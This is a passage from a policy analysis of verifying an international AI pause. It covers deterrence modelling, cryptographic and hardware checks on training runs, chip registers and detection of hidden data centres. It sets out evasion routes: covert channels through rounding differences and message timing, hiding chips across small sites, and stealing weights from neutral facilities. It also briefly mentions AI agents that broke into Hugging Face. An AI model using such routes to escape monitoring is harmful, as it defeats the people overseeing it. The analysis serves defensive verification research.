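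Gan sets *c* at 27, so the countries will accept a monitoring rate of at most 0.056. Monitoring at that rate can deter cheating only while the window is at least 6.9 months. The follower's catch-up time falls below 6.9 months in month 18.9 of a planned 36-month pause. After that, the burden of monitoring strong enough to deter cheating would outweigh the benefit of the pause.

| Change to Gan's example | How long cooperation can last |
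|---|---|
| **None** | To month 18.9 |
| **Monitoring costs half as much** | To month 31.8 |
| **Monitoring costs twice as much** | It never starts |
| **The leader needs two months to restart** | To month 10.9 |
| **Computing power doubles every three months** | To month 10.9 |
| **Both countries do the same safety research, and verify it** | To month 25.5 |

If the monitoring cost is halved, the limit at month 31.8 has a different cause. From then on, the pause is due to end before a cheat could catch up, so the model no longer applies.

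These dates depend on the model's assumptions, so they are not forecasts of how long a real treaty would last. Gan says no evidence guides the values placed on survival and control, and also assumes the monitoring costs. The follower's lag and catch-up time come from an AI Futures Project scenario. In the model, every detected violation is real, and being overtaken during the pause counts as a decisive loss. Yet in Gan's simulation, a leader that waited out the full 36 months would still reach the final level of capability first.

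A pause becomes harder to police if computing power keeps growing, a more general result that depends less on the exact numbers. One possible remedy is to limit that growth. Scher and colleagues would let the Executive Council cap yearly production of AI chips, and in Gan's model the window would stop shrinking if the follower's research capacity stopped growing.

Deterring a government is also a weaker standard than preventing a catastrophe. At the minimum level of monitoring, a cheat would still succeed 68% of the time. At the start of the pause, even the most monitoring both countries would accept would catch only about 49% of violations in time. That may be enough to deter governments if they weigh risks as Gan assumes. It would not satisfy someone who believes, as MIRI does, that a single superintelligence built anywhere could kill everyone.

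A more dangerous race can undermine the agreement. Gan's main example assumes a 40% chance of catastrophe in an open race and 10% under restraint, but the technical part of the model produces 80% and 2.3%. With those figures, the leader would at first rather keep waiting than join the race, so its threat to restart is not credible and monitoring cannot deter the follower. Safety research eventually reduces the danger of racing enough to make the threat credible, but cooperation then works only from month 6.1 to month 10.4.

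### Adding the cost of lost secrets

Gan counts the money and effort that monitoring takes but leaves out the security cost of disclosure, which Coe and Vaynman consider the main obstacle to arms control. Adding this cost is an inference from Gan's formulas, not a result in the paper. Suppose each unit of monitoring also exposes secrets worth *s* to the inspected state. The shortest workable response window becomes

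0.383 × (27 + *s*) / 1.5

If lost secrets raise the cost by a quarter, the minimum rises from 6.9 months to 8.6, and cooperation ends around month 12 instead of month 18.9. If they raise it by about three quarters, the minimum reaches 12 months and the pause can barely start, and at any higher cost it can't start at all.

Both countries must agree to join, so the one with more to lose from inspections would limit how much monitoring the treaty could include. A government that valued its secrets highly might reject monitoring that its rival would readily accept. A verification design that revealed less could therefore prolong the pause as much as one that saved money. Some disclosures would also help the inspecting country develop AI faster. If its inspectors learned efficient training methods, it could break out of the pause more quickly, and the other side would have less time to respond.

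### Do equal rivals make better partners?

The closer the two countries are in computing power and capability, the less time each has to respond if the other cheats. If the follower has as much computing power as the leader but is still six months behind, it catches up in 4.4 months. Deterring it from cheating takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring as in the main example, and cooperation cannot start unless monitoring becomes cheaper. When the countries are also equal in capability, a secret advance puts the cheating country ahead at once. Cooperation is then possible only if a decisive advantage requires a long lead. If the required lead is six months, no agreement works at Gan's baseline cost, but if it is 12 months, cooperation lasts until month 12.4.

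This seems to conflict with past arms control, in which parity has often helped. In the START treaty of 1991, Washington and Moscow accepted equal limits of 6,000 warheads and 1,600 missiles and bombers. Equal limits are easy to defend at home because neither side has to accept permanent inferiority. A few hidden missiles would also have made little difference between countries with thousands of warheads. A hidden AI project could matter much more if a short lead let its owner improve its systems faster and faster.

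Gan's model provides part of the reconciliation, because equal bargaining power helps cooperation even though equal capability shortens the window. In the main example, each country expects half of the control over AI after an open race. If the leader expects 60% instead, the follower gains less from restraint and is more tempted to cheat, so cooperation ends at month 2.9. The best partners would therefore be countries that expect similar results from a race but would each need a long time to turn a secret advance into a decisive advantage.

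### Should rivals keep their algorithms secret?

Limiting what the follower learns from the leader lengthens the response window. If knowledge spreads at half the speed, the follower needs 14.9 months to catch up instead of 12. The MIRI draft would limit this learning by banning the publication of dangerous research. Plan A would instead share nearly all algorithms, which could leave the two countries almost equal before a pause began.

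Secrecy helps less if the follower responds by investing in its own research. In a version of Gan's example, the follower learns less from the leader but makes up the difference with its own research, so only 41% of its progress comes from outside. It then catches up in 7.6 months, and cooperation ends at month 2.5. The follower's own research does not slow as it approaches the leader, and speeds up as computing power grows.

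Openness might also make monitoring cheaper, because many outsiders could look for violations. Suppose it made the countries equal but halved the cost of monitoring, and that a cheating country needed a 12-month lead. Under Gan's formula, cooperation could then last until about month 26, longer than in the original example. Nobody has measured how much openness would save, so we can't use the model to determine whether Plan A or the MIRI draft would give a longer pause.

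Sharing safety research involves less of a conflict. In Gan's model, it makes restraint more valuable without helping the follower catch up, because safety knowledge adds nothing to capability. Real safety methods, however, sometimes increase capability.

### Objections from each aim

People concerned about misuse might object that a pause would deprive defenders of better tools while attackers kept the models already available. Scher and colleagues reply that defence may never catch up with some threats, such as biological weapons. They expect society could eventually secure its computers, but attackers would have an advantage in the meantime. This is a good argument against relying on defence as AI advances. It is a weaker answer to the worry about existing models, which the draft addresses mainly by limiting further training.

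Governments could also misuse the inspection system. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* acknowledges that officials could use some of its measures for surveillance or political repression. Scher and colleagues argue that the present course is more dangerous, because a company that built a controllable superintelligence might give one to ten people unrivalled power. They propose narrow legal powers and oversight by several countries. Their comparison depends on how likely superintelligence is in the near future. If it is far away, governments would be watching researchers for decades to prevent something that was not imminent.

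Some people who fear loss of control want only a short pause, because they hope AI systems will soon be able to do alignment research. Scher and colleagues answer that early systems may be too weak to solve the problem or may be untrustworthy, while stronger ones would be more dangerous to create. Others think the draft treaty is too lenient because it leaves existing chips in place. Without those chips and the factories that make them, a country that broke the treaty might need a decade or more to rebuild, giving others plenty of time to stop it. Scher and colleagues keep the chips because they want people to go on using present AI systems and are optimistic about inspections. Gan's results give the critics some support, since a growing stock of chips steadily reduces the time to respond.

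The draft's enforcement clause is the greatest concern for stability. A member with credible evidence that someone is trying to build superintelligence may carry out cyberattacks or military strikes as a last resort, and the other members agree not to treat this as aggression. Scher and colleagues think that stating the threat openly would deter violations and help limit abuse. The member would have to explain its action publicly, and the Executive Council would review it. But the council decides by consensus, so the United States or China could block a finding against itself. A government that misread ambiguous power readings might bomb a compliant data centre, and the victim would be unlikely to honour a promise not to retaliate.

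A country leaving the treaty would have to give a year's notice and surrender or disable its larger chip clusters and advanced chip-making equipment. It could still be attacked afterwards if it appeared to be developing superintelligence. These rules reduce the risk that a member uses the treaty to prepare for a race, but they could discourage governments from joining.

Another objection is that a rival will cheat because it has so much to gain. Scher replies that superintelligence differs from nuclear weapons because a superintelligence that its makers could not control would destroy them too. This would deter cheating only if governments believed it. In Gan's example, governments put the risk of catastrophe from a single country's breakout at 20%. If they put it at 34% and nothing else changed, a country would do no better by cheating than by complying, even without monitoring. Scher and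 colleagues judged in 2025 that neither the US nor the Chinese government was worried enough to agree to a pause.

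## Can technical design prove compliance without revealing the rest?

Even a pause that both governments want may collapse early if every inspection exposes secrets. An inspection that revealed only its verdict would avoid much of this problem. In *AI Verification*, Harack (2026) claims that new tools could make AI rules credible without requiring states or companies to expose their secrets. He also led the Oxford study that describes such an inspection in detail. He and his colleagues define the ideal as computing that only its owner can observe, where the owner can later prove exactly and completely what took place. No existing system achieves this, though they think existing or near-term hardware could come close.

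### One training run, step by step

The main tool is a cryptographic commitment, a short string calculated from a piece of data with a public formula called a hash function. Changing a single letter of the data gives a different string, and nobody can work backwards from the string to the data. A developer can therefore hand over the string now and the data later, and the recipient can check that the two match.

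The data would go to a neutral data centre that the parties build and secure jointly. Sensitive checks would run there without either side seeing the other's data.

Suppose a treaty forbids training runs above 10²⁵ FLOP and requires a test of whether each large model could help someone build a biological weapon. A Chinese company declares a run of 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and the United States wants to check it.

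1. Engineers from both countries inspect the hardware in the company's data centre and the neutral one. They install sensors that would reveal later tampering.
2. During training, hardware in the company's data centre calculates commitments to the code, the training data and saved copies of the model. The strings go to the American side, while the data stay where they are.
3. After the run, the company sends the data, encrypted, to the neutral data centre.
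4. Computers there recalculate the commitments. If the strings match, the company has supplied the original data.
5. Agreed programs add up the computation, repeat parts of the run to see whether they give the recorded results, and put the Americans' test questions to the model.
6. Only the verdict leaves the building. The neutral data centre then deletes the data.

| | What the American side learns | What the Chinese side learns |
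|---|---|---|
| **Before the run** | The site's location, and the number and arrangement of its chips | How the sensors and checking programs work |
| **During the run** | Strings it cannot read, and when they arrive | Nothing new |
| **During the check** | That the company supplied the data it had committed to | Which programs ran, but not the test questions |
| **Afterwards** | Whether the run kept to the limit and the model passed | The same verdict |

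Matching strings prove that the company has not altered its records, but the records could still be incomplete, because the same chips might also have trained a second model. Inspectors would therefore have to account for all of the chips' time. If 10,000 chips each perform 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, they can perform about 10.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP in 30 days. The declared run accounts for 8 × 10²⁴ of that. The company would have to show, for example with power readings, that the chips were idle or broken for the rest of the time.

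Harack and colleagues acknowledge that the scheme works only for rules that software can test. It is also not enough on its own for AI systems that use the internet while they work, because data can then enter and leave by routes the checks do not cover. The scheme suits a training run on a fixed dataset much better than it suits agents like those that broke into Hugging Face.

### Should the chips or the network supply the evidence?

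The AI chips could produce the commitments through confidential computing, hardware features that let agreed code run on private data and release only the result. Each chip contains a secret key and uses it to sign a statement of what code is running. Recent NVIDIA chips already have these features, so Harack and colleagues think this route could quickly cover an important share of AI computing.

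However, both governments would have to trust the chip, and neither can inspect it fully. A leading chip has tens of billions of transistors in dozens of layers, and the known ways of examining every transistor destroy the chip. Nobody can prove that another chip is identical to the one destroyed. The inspected state also holds the chips and could tamper with them, and NVIDIA did not design the protections on its Hopper generation to withstand sophisticated physical attacks.

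Scale is another difficulty. Ansari reports that NVIDIA's confidential computing does not yet cover work spread over several chips, whereas a leading training run uses hundreds or thousands. Harack and colleagues noted in 2025 that NVIDIA advertised its newer Blackwell chips as able to protect large clusters, but Ansari, writing in April 2026, still describes cluster protection as a feature of a future generation. A treaty should not rely on this protection until independent engineers have tested it on a full cluster.

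The other route is to attach separate hardware to the network cables that calculates commitments to the data passing through them. This hardware can be much simpler than an AI chip, so the two sides could inspect it or build it together in an older type of factory. It would also work with AI chips that have no security features. Harack and colleagues think engineers might design and install it after as little as several months of focused work, but say its cost and difficulty at full scale are unknown.

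Chips working closely together exchange too much data for this equipment to record everything, so it would probably record only the traffic in and out of each group of chips. A state could use both routes at once, so that a cheat would have to defeat two systems that depend on different secrets.

### Fingerprinting a data centre's traffic

Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) propose a specific design for the network route in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*. Every cable between the data centre and the outside world passes through a "Secure Gateway Device", which hashes the traffic and sends only the hashes to the inspecting party. Later, the inspecting party can pick any hash and require the operator to produce the original data in a privacy-preserving facility, which repeats the work and compares the results.

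Optical splitters divide the light in the cables, so each side gets a copy of what the other's equipment transmits and can check it without interfering. Neither side therefore has to trust the other's processors, and the inspected state can confirm that only hashes reach its rival.

The device must also stop the operator from hiding messages in permitted traffic. An operator could encode information in the parts of a network message that the sender can choose freely, so the device overwrites them with random numbers. To produce these, each side commits to a number, both reveal their numbers, and a formula combines them, so neither side can choose the result. The device also releases messages on a fixed schedule, because an operator could encode information in the gaps between them.

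Nobody has built the device. A Python simulation by Cankaya and colleagues handled about 39 megabits a second. They estimate that a site with 100,000 chips could send out 40 gigabytes a second in the worst case, about 8,000 times as much. Other engineers have built equipment that performs the separate tasks at 100 gigabits a second or more, and a large site could use many devices, so this gap is less serious than it looks. The combination remains untested, especially against skilled attackers.

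Storage would be affordable. The operator would have to store up to 1,260 petabytes of traffic a year, on hard drives costing about €22.5 million, or less than 1% of the cost of such a data centre. More efficient record-keeping could reduce the volume many times over.

The most serious leak is in the AI model's own answers. Chips round numbers slightly differently depending on the order they add them in, so repeating a calculation may not give exactly the same result. Inspectors therefore have to tolerate small differences, which an operator could use to hide data. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that this could carry 0.1 bits for each token, or word fragment, that the model produces. If 200,000 chips each produce 2,000 tokens a second, the total is 40 megabits a second, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under three days. This assumes that every chip is fully busy and that the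 operator controls every answer. Faked hardware failures could carry only about a kilobit a day, so the same theft would take some 20 million years.

Reproducing a model's answers exactly would close the larger leak. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, also from June 2026, reports doing this bit for bit without modifying the software that runs the model. Inspectors would need to know the hardware, the software versions, the weights, how the work was divided among chips, and how many requests the chips processed together. Only the number of requests changes much during normal operation. If the result holds in large commercial services, operators could log that number, and inspectors would no longer need to tolerate differences between the original and reproduced answers.

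Even then, forbidden work could take place inside the data centre. The device is meant to stop the results from leaving, but some valuable results are very small. A single bit could reveal which of two training methods did better in a secret experiment. Cankaya and colleagues say that inspectors would also need to check how the chips are being used and physically monitor the data centre to make sure that no other cable or transmitter leads out. The design also does not restrict hidden information entering the data centre.

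### Could chips or mathematics replace the neutral data centre?

A proposal called flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEG, would check compliance where the computation happens. *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies* (Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) describes a secure processor that monitors what goes into and out of an AI chip and blocks forbidden work. A tamper-resistant enclosure would disable the chip if someone tried to open it. Records would not have to leave the site, and the processor could stop a violation before it happened, which is a great advantage when there is little time to respond.

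Ammann helped devise flexHEG, and the article is an argument for funding it. Ansari finds no working prototype and places flexHEG among the mechanisms that still need research. A group of governments would decide which rules the processor enforced, so a country's rivals could vote on what its chips may do. According to Ansari, flexHEG's designers consider fully automatic checking unlikely to be feasible, partly because states would think it violated their sovereignty.

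Zero-knowledge proofs would avoid the need for both the neutral building and the special chips. They prove mathematically that a statement is true without revealing anything else, so a company could prove that a model had passed a test without showing anyone the model. The obstacle is the amount of computation they need. Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, report that existing methods take hundreds of seconds to prove a single answer from a model with billions of weights. At 300 seconds each, proving a million answers a day would require about 3,500 machines running continuously. Anchuri and colleagues propose checking samples of the model's internal activity instead, which takes much less computation but gives statistical evidence rather than a full proof.

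Faster computers may not remove the difficulty entirely. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026) examines whether a check on an AI system's output can be both much quicker than the original computation and completely private. It notes that earlier research found limits on quick checking for computations that consult an outside source of information, even without a privacy requirement.

### How much of this is ready?

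Ansari rates 20 mechanisms on a four-point scale, from ones governments could use today to ideas with no clear way to build them. Several mechanisms have more than one rating because a basic version is much more developed than one that could withstand a hostile state.

| | Monitoring | Verification | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Deployable now** | Cloud billing records, coarse power monitoring, trade data, and recognising AI training at cooperative sites | Physical inspection | Cloud access controls, export controls, and licences that rely on reporting |
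| **Near term** | Customer identity checks, chip registers, locating chips by software, and recognising training despite evasion | Remote checks using existing commercial chip security | External limits on cluster size, and comprehensive controls on chip production |
| **Needs research** | Counting operations on the chip | Proof of what protected hardware ran, proof of training, flexHEG, and remote checks that resist a hostile state | Off-switches, remote disablement, and licences that chips enforce |
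| **Speculative** | None | Cryptographic approval of a run by several parties | Network limits built into chips; remote disablement, for political reasons |

Most mechanisms that are ready observe from outside or rely on the operator's cooperation. For example, software has recognised AI training with 95% accuracy from measurements such as power use and network traffic, but nobody has systematically tested it against operators who disguise their work. Most methods that could prove compliance while hiding the details still need research. Ansari includes the neutral data centre in this group, as part of proof of training.

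The ratings come from a review of published work, and Ansari chose the more cautious rating where sources disagreed. The Oxford forecast that states could verify data-centre rules within about five years assumes a serious effort, and the ratings are compatible with it only if that effort begins.

Ansari also argues that security doesn't have to be perfect. A state with specialised laboratories could probably break into one chip, but it could hardly modify thousands individually. The equipment would be useful if such attacks left evidence for inspectors to find, as broken seals do at a nuclear site. A flaw inserted at the factory is a greater danger because it would affect every chip in the production run.

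Small trials have begun. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, a 2026 article by Amodo, a company that makes verification equipment, describes a pilot on a single rack of NVIDIA H200 chips. Network equipment records the traffic, and a second computation checks it. The article also describes a test site run by the start-up Lucid Computing, where a government-funded team attacks the verification equipment. The team controls the test plan and publishes the results, including failures. This should produce better evidence than a manufacturer's own demonstration, though a few racks cannot reproduce the physical security problems of a site with 100,000 chips.

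*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (2026), a MIRI working paper from June, prioritises equipment that engineers could quickly add to existing data centres. That would avoid the long wait for new chips to replace old ones.

### Which conflicts would remain?

The scheme would help most with training logs. Inspectors could use the logs to measure a training run without showing a rival the methods, settings and failures recorded in them. A government with less to fear from disclosing its records could also provide fuller ones, which would interrupt Daley's feedback loop at its start.

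A data centre's location would be harder to keep secret, because inspectors normally have to visit to examine the hardware. For military computing, Harack and colleagues suggest putting the chips in a shipping container, letting both sides inspect it, and then allowing the owner to move it to a secret place. Sensors inside would keep reporting whether anyone had tampered with it. But a hostile government could locate the containers by causing a small earthquake or an electromagnetic pulse and noting exactly when each container's sensors registered it. Shielding and less precise sensors would reduce this danger, but might also let some tampering go undetected.

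Ordinary monitoring equipment creates similar risks. Harack and colleagues cite evidence that power readings taken 1,000 times a second can reveal data from a chip even when it uses confidential computing. Averages over longer periods do not carry the same risk. Hashes can also reveal data. If the gateway device hashed every token separately, a rival could calculate the hashes of all roughly 200,000 possible tokens in advance and look up which token produced each hash. Cankaya and colleagues would prevent this by hashing longer stretches of text.

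Even a yes-or-no answer reveals something, and several answers together reveal more. Suppose inspectors may ask whether a training run exceeded any figure they choose. If they already know the run used between 10²³ and 10²⁵ FLOP, seven well-chosen questions will narrow the amount down to within about 4%. Asking the same question every month would reveal the timing of a laboratory's work.

*Agentic Witnessing* (2026) proposes limiting the number of questions an inspector can ask and the total information the answers can reveal. An AI auditor inside protected hardware reads the private data and answers only true or false. In trials, it correctly distinguished compliant from non-compliant software, including when the researchers deliberately gave it the wrong code. Only small models could run entirely inside the protected hardware. For harder questions, the auditor relied on a commercial AI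 provider, which then saw some of the data. A Chinese laboratory would be very unlikely to accept an American provider in that role. A strict limit on questions could also leave the inspecting party with none left to follow up a suspicion.

Agreed tests can also miss dangers that nobody thought to test for. METR faced this problem when it had to justify each question to AI companies in advance, and a neutral data centre that released only verdicts would face it too.

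None of this equipment can find a data centre that a government has not declared, so the value of a finding of compliance depends on how many chips the inspectors have missed. The equipment also cannot settle who may own frontier AI. Two governments could use it to enforce a monopoly, or a large group of countries could use it to check safety rules that applied equally to all. An analysis in War on the Rocks adds that verification cannot create a shared interest in restraint where none exists.

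Governments would still have to decide how much doubt to accept. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that if an operator has falsified one record in 1,000, checking 3,200 random records has a 96% chance of detecting it. If only one in 10,000 is false, the chance falls to 27%, and inspectors would need about 30,000 checks to reach 95%. Engineers can calculate these odds but cannot settle whether the remaining risk is tolerable, just as seismologists could not settle whether there should be three inspections a year or seven.

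### A new target for thieves

The neutral data centre would protect secrets from the inspecting party by gathering them in one building. It needs a saved copy of the model to repeat part of a training run, and the finished model to test for dangerous abilities, so in both cases complete weights leave the developer's custody. If many countries used the same facility, a single break-in could give a thief the best models of several companies.

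If each site has the invented 2% yearly risk of theft used earlier, keeping a model permanently at a second site would double the total risk to about 4%. Deleting the model promptly should reduce the added risk. If the model stayed for only one week a year and the risk depended only on time, the second site would add about 0.04 percentage points. But an intruder who already had hidden access could copy each model as it arrived, so short stays would then give little protection.

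Harack and colleagues propose several safeguards. The facility could encrypt everything that leaves with keys from both sides. Inspectors from both countries could check the hardware, control who enters and watch for added equipment. The parties could publish the designs and pay outsiders to find flaws. If the only permitted output were a verdict, nobody could smuggle a whole model out through the official channel. These measures would do less to stop a corrupt insider or an intruder who found another way in.

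The inspecting party could also use its test to extract secrets covertly. The inspected state would want to examine the test, but a developer who has seen the questions can prepare the model for them. Harack and colleagues suggest making the general testing system public while keeping the questions secret, and developing further tests to confirm that each evaluation measures only what its author claims. They accept that these further tests may never be perfect.

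The security of the building itself remains unproven. AI companies probably cannot yet keep out a capable state, and Harack and colleagues expect robust security to take years of intense work. Cutting all outside connections would make theft harder, but they say it is unclear how a rival could then reliably verify what happens inside. Amodo is still working on ways to wipe computer memory, and inspectors would need proof that the wiping had worked.

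Some possible remedies make another part of the problem worse. Testing a model at the company's own site would avoid sending the weights abroad, but the inspecting party would have to trust hardware controlled by the state it suspects. Harack and colleagues suggest several neutral data centres in different countries so that each could check the others' verdicts, but every extra site that received the weights would give thieves another chance to steal them.

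The parties would also need a plan for a breakdown in relations while models were inside. They could allow either government to erase everything immediately without the other's consent. Little would be lost, because the company would still have the original data and the parties could still use the commitments to check whether it supplied the same data again. But a government that expected to fail a check could erase everything to delay it.

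## Which aims can share one verification system?

Sharing equipment could save a lot of money, because all three aims concern the same chips, data centres and companies. But a government that erased a shared neutral data centre to delay one check would also stop every other check that relied on it. How much governments can share depends on how much of the same evidence the aims need.

Seven components could supply that evidence. A chip register records how many advanced chips exist and who holds them, site declarations list the data centres, and workload checks show what the chips have been used for. Weight custody means the guards, encryption and access rules that protect model weights. Capability tests measure dangerous abilities, and research inspections cover experiments and methods. Governments use incident notices to tell each other when something has gone wrong.

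Suppose a treaty combines the three sample rules: guarded weights, approved safety cases for large training runs, and advance notice to the rival. In the table below, "needed" means inspectors could not check the rule without the component, and "harmful" means the component, in its usual form, would work against the aim. The ratings are judgments, and several are debatable.

| | Misuse aim | Loss-of-control aim | Stability aim |
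|---|---|---|---|
| **Chip register** | Useful: makes smuggling harder | Needed: shows who could start a large run | Needed: shows whether the rival could be hiding one |
| **Site declarations** | Neutral: most commercial sites are already known | Needed: tell inspectors where to go | Needed: make any undeclared site a violation |
| **Workload checks** | Useful: can expose a customer who trains a dangerous model | Needed: measure each run | Needed: show that no run went unannounced |
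| **Weight custody** | Needed: it is the rule itself | Useful: makes it harder for a model to copy itself elsewhere | Neutral: prevents theft but can look like concealment |
| **Capability tests** | Needed: identify the models to guard | Needed: supply evidence for the safety case | Harmful: scores show a rival how far behind it is |
| **Research inspection** | Harmful: spreads methods | Useful, and needed if the limit is low | Harmful: exposes the most secrets |
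| **Incident notices** | Useful: others can close the same gap | Useful: developers learn from each other's failures | Needed: help to distinguish an accident from an attack |

### Arguments over the ratings

The chip register comes closest to serving all three aims. Avellar and Grunewald (2026) describe checks on whether exported chips stay in authorised places, whether the buyers are legitimate, and whether anyone uses the chips for prohibited purposes in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*. They think the United States could introduce these checks within about a year, and that the same methods could help monitor international agreements. American arms exports offer a precedent. Wasil and colleagues explain that under the State Department's Blue Lantern programme, officials check buyers before granting a licence and again after delivery.

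The chip register, however, is not enough to prevent misuse. It may stop a new developer from assembling 10,000 chips, but a thief who already has the weights needs only enough chips to run the model.

The effect of weight custody on stability is hard to judge. Heavy guarding can alarm a rival, but it could also prevent a crisis, because if a third country stole a model and used it in an attack, the victim might blame the country that built it. The two effects may roughly cancel out if the guarded site is on the list of declared sites.

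Custody of model weights would not resolve the current American accusations of theft against Chinese firms. On 8 September 2026, three US government agencies accused six Chinese firms, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba, of "malicious campaigns" of distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of another developer's model. China called the accusation groundless, according to The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*. Distillation requires only a customer's access to the model, so it can continue even when the weights are guarded.

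Capability tests harm stability mainly by revealing exact scores, so reporting only pass or fail would remove most of the harm. The tests could even become necessary if both governments had promised to limit AI capabilities, as they would under Plan A.

The ratings for research inspection are the most disputed. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* proposes "Whole-Lab Inspection", in which American and Chinese inspectors would enter the leading AI companies and read their internal communications and work logs. It argues that governments could begin a slowdown this way without waiting for privacy-preserving technology. The inspections might well expose forbidden work, since a large project leaves many traces in staff messages. But inspectors would also learn how the company trains its models, so the table rates research inspection as harmful to the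 other two aims.

Supporters of Plan A would reply that shared methods remove the fear of a hidden lead, but this works only once both governments have accepted rough equality, which a rule about advance notice does not require. For the loss-of-control aim, the inspectors' task depends on the compute limit. They can concentrate on approving and measuring large runs if the limit is high. With a low limit, they also have to watch research, because a better algorithm could soon let a few hidden chips do the forbidden work.

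Stability requires incident notices, but neither the United States nor China has all the domestic arrangements needed to produce them. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology policy analyst Paul Triolo explains that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on a threshold for notifying each other. Lee and Hedlin's *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA* points out that no US federal law specifically requires AI companies to report safety incidents to the government. China has more regulation but divides oversight among several agencies and has no specialised central body for AI safety.

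### How many missing chips can a treaty tolerate?

Two aims may need the same component at very different levels of accuracy. Suppose a country declares 100,000 chips, each able to perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, and uses them at 40% of capacity. Together they would perform 10²⁶ FLOP in about 29 days. If the country also had 2,000 undeclared chips and used them at the same rate, those would need about four years to perform 10²⁶ FLOP but only two weeks to perform 10²⁴.

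An error of 2% in the register is therefore tolerable if the treaty forbids secret runs above 10²⁶ FLOP, because inspectors would have years to find the missing chips. If the limit is 10²⁴, the same error is fatal. The number of chips that inspectors can afford to miss is

*N* = *C* / (*r* × *T*)

where *C* is the limit in FLOP, *r* is the number of useful operations each chip performs in a second, and *T* is the time, in seconds, that the treaty should leave before a hidden run could reach the limit. If the parties want a year, they can miss about 7,900 chips under a limit of 10²⁶, but only 79 under a limit of 10²⁴.

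Actual proposals differ even more than this. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals, four of which set a strict limit on training. The limit is 10²⁴ FLOP in the MIRI draft, 10²⁵ in *Building the Pause Button*, and 10²⁷ in both *A Narrow Path* and *Keep the Future Human*. By the same one-year standard, inspectors could miss a thousand times as many chips under a limit of 10²⁷ as under the MIRI draft.

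Koopmanschap and Barten also estimate what inspectors could find. Their unit is the H100, a chip about as fast as those in the example.

| Chips at a hidden site | Power | Time to 10²⁶ FLOP | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP | Can outsiders find it if nobody disguises it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **100,000** | 100 MW | 29 days | 7 hours | Yes |
| **10,000** | 10 MW | 9.5 months | 3 days | Mostly |
| **2,000** | 2 MW | 4 years | 2 weeks | Much less often |
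| **100** | 0.1 MW | 79 years | 9.5 months | Hardly, since it fits in a 12-metre container |

The main clue is the cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 chips needs cooling towers or large water-cooled machinery, which look out of place beside a building of only 2,000 square metres. At a site with 1,000 chips, the equipment resembles what hospitals and supermarkets have on their roofs.

Koopmanschap and Barten rely on one test, in which software that classifies satellite images found every data centre above 10 MW and missed all four below it. Four is a very small sample, and a classifier that found half of all small sites would still miss four in a row about 6% of the time. Koopmanschap and Barten accept that smaller sites may be detectable with more effort and that intelligence agencies may have better methods. They also warn that if a state actively hid a site, outsiders could not rule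 out a site with as many as 10,000 to 100,000 chips, although hiding 100,000 would be difficult.

Ownership records reveal more chips than satellites do, but they may not show where the chips are. The research organisation Epoch AI, whose data Koopmanschap and Barten use, traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to a company. It had identified the buildings that house just 15% of the total, because it was looking only for large sites. Koopmanschap and Barten expect investigators could trace much of the remainder, leaving about a million chips unaccounted for.

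The AI Futures Project is more optimistic and expects governments with access to sales records to find 98.5% of chips. Even then, about 300,000 of the 20.2 million would be missing. If they all belonged to one state and matched the speed in the example, they could perform 10²⁶ FLOP in about ten days. That state might spread them over 150 sites of 2,000 chips each, below the size that satellites reliably detect. A high limit therefore makes the task easier only if the number of missing chips stays small.

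Koopmanschap and Barten think tracking new chips is more likely to succeed than finding old ones, because very few companies make the essential parts. If every new chip were registered, inspectors would have to search for hidden chips only when the treaty began, and any they missed would age and wear out. But better algorithms would reduce the computation needed for a dangerous model, so the parties might have to lower the limit even as the register became more complete.

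Lower limits also produce more false suspicions. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate that 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide draw more than 10 MW, and 10,000 to 30,000 draw more than 0.1 MW. Inspectors looking for very small sites would have to investigate many innocent ones, and every mistaken accusation could damage the trust that the stability aim depends on.

Workload sensors raise a similar problem. Daily averages of power use may be enough to check that a country announced a month-long run. But 100,000 declared chips can perform 10²⁴ FLOP in seven hours, so checking a low compute limit would require much more frequent readings, which reveal more about other work. One set of sensors could serve both rules only if the parties installed equipment precise enough for the stricter one and stopped the other side from seeing the extra detail.

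### Combining the aims in pairs

The loss-of-control and stability aims are the easiest to combine because both concern governments and companies that can afford very large training runs, and both need the chip register, site declarations and workload checks. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) suggests that an ideal agreement might require an approved safety case. It analyses compute limits instead, because researchers do not yet understand AI safety well enough to define a safety-case rule in detail. For now, inspectors pursuing either aim would begin by measuring computation.

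The stability and loss-of-control aims need different people to receive the results. For stability, a rival needs to know the date and size of each training run. For loss of control, a safety panel needs the developer's evidence about the model's behaviour, which could teach the rival how to build the model. The stability aim should not extend to giving the rival this evidence, because the rival can plan for a new model if it knows the size of the run and whether the panel approved the model.

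Enforcing a low limit would require inspections as intrusive as those in the MIRI draft. Governments might accept them if they thought an uncontrollable system was close. If they refused the inspections, they would have to raise the limit until they could check it with access that both sides tolerated, and protection against loss of control would be weaker.

The misuse and loss-of-control aims can share weight custody and capability tests. Neither component requires a rival's inspectors, since a national institute could test the models and a national regulator could audit their security. Other countries would then have to trust those bodies or check their work from time to time. Funding is a more immediate obstacle. Lee and Hedlin report that the main American testing agency has a yearly budget of $15 million, compared with almost $90 million for its British counterpart, although American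 developers released 59 notable models in 2025 and British developers released one.

These aims conflict over how many people should see the evidence in a safety case. Vetted reviewers from several institutions should see it instead of the public, because they could find many of the mistakes, though probably not all, without spreading dangerous methods widely. A model may be too weak to escape human control but still able to help someone grow a pathogen, so it should have to pass tests for both loss of control and misuse before its developer may release it.

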